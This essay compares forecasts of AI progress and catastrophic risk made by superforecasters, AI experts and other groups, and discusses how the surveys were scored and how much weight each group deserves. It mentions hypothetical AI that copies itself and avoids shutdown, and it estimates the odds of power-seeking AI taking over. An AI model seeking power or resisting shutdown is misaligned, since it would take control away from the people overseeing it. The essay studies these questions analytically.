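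About a quarter of the industry respondents in LEAP work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the categories "experts" and "frontier lab staff" overlap. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts. When the organisers compared these groups in pairs, 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, not far above the 5% expected by chance.

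In these early rounds, superforecasters and experts also mostly agreed with each other, and their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%. For instance, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.

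In these rounds, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert's prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, a figure that has been widely quoted. Murphy and colleagues originally presented it as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question didn't measure that, because someone certain that 23% of the panel will pick a scenario gives the same answer as someone very unsure what the share will be. The institute later corrected the wording.

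### What happened to the forecasts

Several of LEAP's questions have resolved or can no longer resolve as forecast. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared his own and other people's forecasts with events up to October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
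| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | Experts: 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

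All of these forecasts were too low or looked likely to be, and the mathematics forecast was the worst. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more on FrontierMath for 2030, and models reached that score about four years earlier. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, but the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

Hardly anyone foresaw how this would affect research mathematics. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. An early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast for 2040, but a quarter of the experts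 had put the chance below 30%. Todd's estimate for the end of 2027 was 7%, which he calls "woefully off".

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them (33%). The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. On that view, the number of problems AI could solve rose from three to five, rather than from one to five. The median expert forecast for 2026 was still too low, and GPT-5.2 had already reached the 33% that was the median forecast for the end of 2030.

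Todd's scoring is informal. He chose which forecasts to look at, and he had already argued in public that AI might match humans by 2030, so fast progress makes his general view look right. But he counts his own misses, and the institute separately reached a similar conclusion about the benchmarks. He gives two reasons for predicting slower progress than occurred. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so his forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misread benchmark scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and at the same rate of growth it would later go from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Extending a trend worked very well in the XPT, but it depends on choosing the right trend and the right scale.

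Another set of forecasters did better on benchmarks. The median forecast of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed was almost exactly right for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and higher than the forecast Todd made months later for the end of 2026. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research, forecasting 1.1 when the actual score was 1.13, but they overestimated the best score on a well-known software engineering test, forecasting 88% when it was 80.9%. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, though mostly five years or less. The organisers found most respondents through a newsletter and social media posts about AI progress.

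Belief in rapid progress doesn't seem to explain why these people did well. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, but that half scored no better on the benchmarks than the rest, and if anything slightly worse. Timing probably mattered more. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, with a FrontierMath score far above the previous record. The median forecast was well below the eventual result before the announcement and a little above it afterwards. Following the latest results closely, which people can do without being specialists, seems to have helped more than a general view about where AI was heading.

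### How the superforecasters changed their minds

The XPT's superforecasters were very sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while experts gave a 9% chance.

By spring 2026, superforecasters and experts no longer differed much in their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers LEAP's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The organisers defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both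 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. Someone who gives that an 80% chance would reach an overall probability of 50% somewhat later than the stated median. Under the experts' forecasts, which give a 75% chance of AGI by 2065 if it arrives at all, that would be roughly the late 2050s. The three-year gap between the two groups is small compared with this uncertainty, and it matters more that the superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than the experts do.

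Superforecasters also expected AI to handle longer tasks sooner than experts or the public did. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a human expert would need. The median superforecaster expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters and experts may both have underestimated the pace of progress again. The best measured result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and had reached 3.1 hours before it closed, nearly what both groups had expected for the end of the year.

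The change came from people revising their answers, not from new people joining. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the organisers asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which closed about half the gap between the two groups.

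This shift is roughly what one would hope to see from people selected partly for changing their minds. It also means that their views on AI depend heavily on the year they were asked. Quoting the 2022 forecasts as the considered view of the most accurate forecasters would be misleading, because superforecasters on the newer panel seem to have given up that view of AI progress.

In LEAP's fifth round, in February 2026, panellists predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment. Even 2028 may be late, since several systems were already statistically level with superforecasters by July. Superforecasters were the domain experts on this question, so the people who knew the subject best again expected the fastest progress.

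### Benchmarks and the outside world

A sceptic could object that these results cover only tests, which have tidy questions with clear answers. The machine-learning tasks in the Epoch AI survey gave quick feedback, whereas a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and months of not knowing whether an idea works. Companies also train models to do well on closely watched tests. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only at the slower rate sceptics predict. If that is right, forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks may have been about right on how quickly models become useful.

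Revenue is the main evidence against this. Customers have to find a model useful, or at least expect to, before they pay for it, and a company can't raise its sales by training its models on the test questions. Forecasters underestimated revenue more badly than they underestimated most benchmarks. Respondents to the Epoch AI survey, who were more bullish about AI than almost anyone, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, the lowest share for any question.

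The survey's organisers had supplied an out-of-date starting figure, which caused part of the error. With better data, it would have been about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd, by contrast, forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which he now thinks may be too high.

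Other measures of AI's effects fit the sceptic's view better. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Respondents to the Epoch AI survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about 0.6%. So forecasters underestimated what AI could do and how fast customers would pay for it, but they were right that the wider economy would take longer to change. Revenue is better evidence of AI's usefulness than test scores are, but neither measures how dangerous AI is.

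The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain levels of ability. One such level was matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

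This time the mistake directly affects their risk estimates. The median expert had put the annual risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI passed that test by early 2026. Most participants expected AI to need at least five years to pass, but it passed almost at once, which implies a fivefold increase in risk by the median expert's own estimates. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers, so their forecasting skill did not prevent the mistake.

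The experts might not give an estimate of 1.5% today. They also thought that safeguards could undo most of the increase. In a related scenario, where AI helped half of non-experts to make influenza virus, better protection of the models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA lowered the estimated risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Passing a written test is also different from helping somebody cause an epidemic. But a low estimate of risk that assumes AI is years away from some ability is only as reliable as the forecast of when that ability will arrive, and both groups have mostly predicted that abilities would arrive later than they did.

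## What superforecasters and AI experts say about catastrophe

Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, and in 2022 they also gave a much lower chance of catastrophe than AI experts did. Their low risk figures would deserve little weight if they came from expecting slow progress. That expectation probably explains some of the gap, but most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens once very capable AI exists, and events have not yet shown which side is right about that.

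### The 2022 figures

The table gives the XPT's median forecasts for 2100. The experts are AI specialists in the AI rows and come from every field in the tournament in the other rows.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
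| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The groups disagreed mainly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen, and less about how bad it would be. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to kill everyone, and experts 25%. These percentages are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

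The superforecasters' figures are lower than the experts', but Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that even the totals for human extinction seem very big. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than their figure for AI. But when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

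According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear war. So some of the gap seems to reflect a general difference in how dangerous people think the world is, which knowing more about machine learning would not explain.

Estimates of very small risks also depend on how a survey asks for them. In a companion survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions also gave different example probabilities. One of the institute's employees thought tournament participants were less susceptible to this effect, since most of the experts already had firm views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect could matter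 when the estimates in dispute are 0.38% and 3%.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

The XPT paid participants a bonus for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. This was a form of reciprocal scoring, which is used when the outcome is too far off to check.

An example shows why this might reward honest work. Two groups study the same question without talking to each other, and an organiser pays each for predicting the other's median. Each group knows that the other is reading the same evidence and trying to guess its answer. Unless both groups know of some convention to settle on, their best guess is whatever careful study of the evidence suggests. Each group therefore has a reason to look for the truth, even if nobody ever learns the answer.

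In practice, forecasters often do have a convention to follow. The XPT's background material listed earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them exactly 5%, and a participant could score quite well by assuming that others would stay near those numbers. Reciprocal scoring also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If both groups overlook the same danger, the person who best predicts their answers may understand forecasters well without having any special knowledge of AI.

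XPT participants could dissent and still earn the bonus for predicting others' forecasts. Someone who believed the risk was 10% could say so while correctly predicting that most superforecasters would say less than 1%. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, which makes the bonus harder to win for anyone with an unusual view.

The tournament participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower risks of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median chance of extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. This pattern is hard to interpret. Better forecasters may see less danger, and there is some evidence that people who predict others' answers well are also more accurate on short-range questions. But low estimates were also more common, and people with common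 opinions should find it easier to predict what others think.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

After the XPT changed few minds, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people and much more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports the results.

The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruism community. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the two groups' medians don't represent superforecasters and AI experts in general.

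The main forecast was the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and wrote summaries of each other's positions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

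The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussions. The final medians still differed by a factor of about 170.

The institute judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case does not seem to explain the disagreement. But a reader of its announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the claim that began the concerned group's own, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The omission matters because it affects who has to prove what. People will want evidence that things will go well if they think survival needs a long run of successes, but evidence that things will go badly if they think extinction needs a long run of disasters.

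Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and most change their views about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. The institute calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap on average.

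No single question was likely to do much better. If the two sides had agreed that one event by 2030 would settle the matter, and roughly how likely it was, they would have disagreed less to begin with. A more informative finding is that many common topics of argument, including AI's near-term economic effects and progress on many of its capabilities, were poor cruxes, because being right about them would not have persuaded the other side about extinction.

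The two groups even agreed about how capable AI would become this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics also thought that AI was less likely to develop goals that could lead to extinction, that killing every last person would remain difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger.

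The two groups were closer, in relative terms, on outcomes less severe than extinction. The sceptics' median forecast was a 1% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, while the concerned group's was 32%. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with 170-fold for extinction. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Many sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high.

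The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on their continents, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader defended this use of theory, arguing that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory of why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too. This is a serious objection, but tournaments had rewarded most of the sceptics for relying on base rates, so they may be slow to accept an argument that the base rates don't apply.

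Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds about AI risk. Learning from peers is sensible, but as a result 11 people who agree may have far fewer than 11 independent opinions.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* helps locate the disagreement more exactly. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, broke the risk into six claims about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2023 Good Judgment had a group of superforecasters review the report and give their own probabilities for the claims. Open Philanthropy also paid for this review.

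| Claim | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build and afford AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
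| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three claims. Their probabilities multiply to a 42% chance that people will be able and motivated to build such AI and will find it hard to make safe, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. They were much less worried about the last three claims, where their probabilities multiply to 0.5% and Carlsmith's to about 25%. They accepted much of the technical case for concern, but they thought the resulting failures would probably stay limited and that people would keep control.

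Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, which was his overall estimate. The superforecasters' multiply to only 0.2%, but their stated overall estimate was 1%. The difference may arise because people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the next, and combining the group's answers one step at a time misses this. Since the superforecasters' estimate varies fivefold with the method used, its exact value deserves little weight.

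The superforecasters also gave higher estimates for longer periods. On a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. Carlsmith read their arguments and moved his estimate only slightly towards theirs, partly because he already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

Samotsvety, another group of accomplished forecasters, studied Carlsmith's report too and came to a very different conclusion. The small group recruited most of its members for their records on public forecasting sites, and a few are also superforecasters. They discussed the report section by section over several weeks, although some members only skimmed it. In 2022, 11 members forecast the chance that AI with goals its makers did not intend would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Their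 combined forecast was 25%, and individual forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

Samotsvety's question covers 30 more years than Carlsmith's and is about takeover. The superforecasters thought a takeover would have only a 40% chance of being an existential catastrophe. Dividing their 1% estimate for existential catastrophe by 0.4 gives a rough takeover estimate of 2.5%, which is still a tenth of Samotsvety's.

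The group had recruited some members through social connections, which it acknowledged tilted it towards effective altruism. Excluding members who were already deeply involved in that movement when they joined leaves only five people and lowers the estimate sharply, to 14%. But 14% is still far above the superforecasters' figure, so an outsider who decides to trust forecasters with excellent short-range records still has to choose which ones.

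### The panel in 2026

LEAP returned to these questions in its ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists forecast the chance of AI catastrophe under two scenarios for progress up to 2030: slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for each scenario, and the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives them without any assumption about progress.

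| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | No assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

With no assumption about AI progress, LEAP's experts gave a figure for 2100 that is less than half the 12% AI experts gave in the XPT. It was lower even though AI had improved faster in between than most forecasters expected. The most likely explanation is that LEAP drew on a broader set of experts, though the wording was not identical either. Someone who quotes "what AI experts think" can report a risk more than twice as high by choosing the XPT's panel over LEAP's.

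The institute's summary gives median forecasts of catastrophe only for experts, but it compares the groups on smaller disasters. Panellists forecast the chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance of one by then. Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

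Superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts on this question, so they are not complacent about AI in general. But a tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50, and people can easily agree about the risk of 50 deaths while disagreeing about the risk of losing a tenth of humanity. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to make an enormous one less likely by prompting governments to act in time.

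Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models, but it was some evidence that governments will intervene. That evidence should matter more to the sceptics' case than another benchmark score.

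The definition of catastrophe can affect these estimates even more than the choice of panel. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030. The two results are compatible because the MIT survey set a far lower threshold for catastrophe.

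### From accuracy to risk

The near-zero correlation in the XPT between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk probably rules out a strong relationship, but a modest one could have gone undetected. Accuracy was measured on only 38 resolved questions, many of them not about AI, and such a noisy measure of skill makes any real relationship look weaker. About a hundred people seem to have finished the tournament, and with a sample that size, a correlation of 0.2 would be barely distinguishable from zero.

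The questions may also have been unable to distinguish the two sides. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed much more about nearer-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. One reader of the tournament's announcement pointed to surprisingly high agreement between the most and least concerned forecasters on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people make nearly the same forecasts for 2024, the results can't show which of them is right about 2100.

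In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing risk estimates from four leading AI models. Their median estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, more than twice the LEAP experts' figure. For 2050, the models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). As with human forecasters, the models' skill on short-range questions doesn't show which of these figures is closer to the truth. The models were also trained on much of what people have written about AI risk, so their estimates are hardly independent evidence.

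Mistakes about capabilities can still distort an estimate of risk, and the LEAP medians show roughly by how much. Suppose there are only two possibilities, slow progress with a 2% risk by 2100 and rapid progress with a 10% risk. If p is the chance of rapid progress, then

risk = p × 10% + (1 − p) × 2%

A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 20% chance gets a risk estimate of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Tripling that chance to 60% raises the estimate to 6.8%, which is not quite double, because part of the risk exists even if progress is slow. Even if rapid progress were certain, the estimate would be only 10%, half of what the concerned group gave in 2023 for the narrower outcome of existential catastrophe.

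These sums are illustrative, because they ignore moderate progress and an average of two groups' medians need not be anyone's median. But they fit the experts' other answers fairly well. They reproduce the forecasts experts gave with no assumption about progress if the chance of rapid progress is set at about 24% for the 2030 figures, 25% for the 2050 figures and 38% for the 2100 figures.

Superforecasters' own answers also show that expecting slow progress lowered their estimate of the risk a good deal. In a follow-up survey to the XPT, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, but it was 1% if AGI or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. Even that was only a third of the 3% that AI experts gave without assuming that AGI would arrive.

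A reader can therefore correct for superforecasters' record on AI progress without discarding their view of the risk. Their low figures from 2022 should go up, perhaps by a factor of two to four, but they would still be below most figures from AI risk specialists.

### Larsen's case for ignoring superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks superforecasters' opinions on AI risk should barely change anyone's mind. Larsen sees four good reasons to defer to someone: they have a visible record in the exact subject; they come from a field, such as mathematics, that selects hard for being right; they keep making arguments that hold up when checked; or they are honest and much cleverer than the person deferring. In Larsen's view, superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI.

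Larsen points out that superforecasters have a poor record on AI benchmarks, and that becoming one doesn't require anything like the mastery that mathematicians need. The superforecasters Larsen has talked to seemed smart and reasonable but didn't know much about AI. Their main argument was that new technologies have hardly ever threatened humanity with extinction. Larsen thinks this is the wrong comparison, because superintelligent AI would be more like a new and cleverer species than like another invention. Larsen also thinks groups reason better when their members think for themselves, since people who defer to each other produce fewer new ideas and pass on each other's mistakes.

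The point about their record is the strongest, and the scores Todd compiled support it. But the 2023 collaboration and the Carlsmith reviews both suggest that the main disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes very capable. A good record on benchmarks is only indirect evidence about that.

According to one reply to Larsen, the outcome depends on what AI can do, how governments regulate it and how quickly people adopt it, and nobody has a proven record of forecasting all three. Superforecasters at least have a record on politics. The reply accepts that their mistakes should shift some trust towards people who predicted AI progress better, but questions how much a few good forecasts about benchmarks should count in favour of someone's wider worldview.

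A former Metaculus employee supported Larsen, saying that many of the professional forecasters they had questioned seemed unaware of the arguments for AI risk and uninterested in them. That may well be true of a typical superforecaster who answers a survey, but the sceptics of 2023 studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours and ended with a forecast of 0.12%.

Larsen's critic also objects that part of the argument is circular. Larsen rejects superforecasters' reasoning because it relies on base rates, and rejects the base rates because of a particular view of AI, which is itself in dispute. Larsen accepts the description but not the criticism, because judging whether someone's arguments are correct is a normal way to decide whether to trust them, and people can only do that using their own judgment.

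That is a fair answer for someone who already understands the subject, but it doesn't help a person who can't assess the arguments and so is looking for someone to trust. That person can use Larsen's first reason, because anyone can look up how forecasts turned out. They can't use the claim that superforecasters argue badly without first taking Larsen's side.

Superforecasters seem less likely to give low estimates if the danger is great than if it is small, so their views should count as some evidence. The sceptics in the 2023 project named demonstrations that would raise their estimates, and LEAP's superforecasters have already brought their AGI forecasts into line with the experts'. They do respond to evidence, although perhaps too late if the danger gives little warning.

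Suppose forecasters had a 90% chance of giving low estimates if the danger were small, and a 60% chance if it were great, because they often miss such dangers. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely would be 60% confident that the danger was small after hearing low estimates. These probabilities are guesses, but low estimates can be slightly reassuring even from forecasters who would miss a real danger more often than not.

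## Does classified information make forecasts better?

Superforecasters work from public sources. Intelligence analysts can read those too, along with intercepted messages and reports from spies. They can ignore any secrets that turn out to be useless, so they ought to forecast at least as accurately. This argument from access is sound for an ideal reasoner, whose expected Brier score never gets worse with extra information.

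In practice, classified information improves a forecast only if it is relevant to the question and the forecaster sees it, interprets it correctly and doesn't trust it more than it deserves.

An invented example shows how much misplaced trust in a source can worsen a forecast. Suppose public information gives a 30% chance that one country will invade another this year. A forecaster who says 30% can expect a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). An agency also has a source in the first country's government. A strong source would warn of an invasion 80% of the time if one were coming and 10% of the time if not, while a weak source would do so 60% and 40% of the time. The table shows the expected scores of an analyst who updates by Bayes' rule and one who says 90% after any warning and 10% after silence.

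| | Updates correctly | Always says 90% or 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong source | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Weak source | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The strong source roughly halves the error, even for the overconfident analyst. The weak source hardly helps the careful analyst, because its warning should raise the estimate only from 30% to 39%. The overconfident analyst with a weak source does much worse than someone who never saw the classified information, and worse than someone who answers 50% to every question.

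### The 30% claim

On 1 November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the top forecasters in IARPA's tournament had been about 30% more accurate than the average intelligence analyst, even though the analysts had access to intercepts. The following April, The Washington Times (2014) reported that the top 1% of forecasters had beaten people with classified information by 30%. If that were true, it would seriously weaken the argument that access to classified information makes forecasts better.

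People usually trace the claim to a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues. The study compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those of the intelligence community's internal prediction market. Analysts in that market used points to trade shares in possible outcomes, and a share's price served as the group's probability. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market on 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The Brier scores were about 0.15 for the project's method and 0.23 for the market.

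Ignatius can't have been relying on all of those results, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when the column appeared. The bigger problem is that Goldstein's team did not test superforecasters on their own. The winning method, All Surveys Logit, weighted and combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, and pushed the combined probabilities closer to 0 or 100%.

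A 2017 paper by Mellers and colleagues, who had run the project, mistakenly described the study as a win for superforecasters. The research consultancy Arb made the same mistake in its review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), and corrected it after a reader objected. Good Judgment later confirmed that no pool had contained only superforecasters.

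### How much of the gap came from secrets

Arb's main criticism is that the project could choose among about twenty ways of combining its volunteers' forecasts, while the analysts had only their market. The project's own market did about as well as the analysts', and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), by the two people who run Arb, puts the outsiders' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

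Much of the 34.7% therefore probably came from better statistics. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* gives this some support. In that experiment, traders had to state their own probability before each trade, which let the researchers compare two ways of pooling the same people's opinions. When combined with good algorithms, the stated probabilities were at least as accurate as the market's prices. But this doesn't show that better statistics can make forecasts a third more accurate, and nobody has tried the project's algorithm on the analysts' forecasts, so the size of the effect remains a guess.

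Goldstein's team picked All Surveys Logit after seeing the results, which is normally a reason for suspicion. But several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it, so choosing it afterwards can't explain much of the gap.

The two groups also took part for different reasons. The volunteers received gift cards worth about $150 for a year's work. In a comment on Arb's review, Christian Ruhl pointed out that intelligence analysts tend to specialise, while the questions covered the whole world. An expert on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. Only a limited number of people can trade on a classified market, and prices are less reliable as forecasts when there are few traders. The market may therefore have understated how well analysts could forecast in their own fields.

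Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler partly answer the point about aggregation. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own market, which was not significantly more or less accurate than All Surveys Logit on the same questions. If the same had held a year earlier, a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts' market by a wide margin. That may well be right, but the inference combines results from two different years, and there can be a real difference in accuracy even when a comparison finds no significant one.

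Well-combined forecasts from outsiders still beat the analysts' market, and outsiders in a similar market roughly matched it. Access to classified information gave the analysts no visible lead, but it may have helped on a few questions. Suppose it halved the error on one question in ten and made no difference to the rest. If all the questions were equally hard, the average error would fall by only 5%. A study too small to confirm a 10% difference could not reliably detect that, even though the questions it helped with might be the ones a government cared about most.

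Classified information may also have made the analysts' forecasts worse. Ruhl cites experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret, which researchers call the secrecy heuristic. Nobody knows whether this affected the analysts' market, but the overconfident analyst in the example above scores badly because of the same mistake.

### How official forecasts have scored

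Intelligence agencies have seldom scored the forecasts in their written reports, which are their main way of communicating. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman recall in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many intelligence professionals resisted scoring and preferred to have critics review an analysis. Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that many scholars and officials think critics of the American agencies generalise unfairly from a handful of cases, but that nobody can check this without systematic scores. A few researchers have nevertheless scored official forecasts in bulk.

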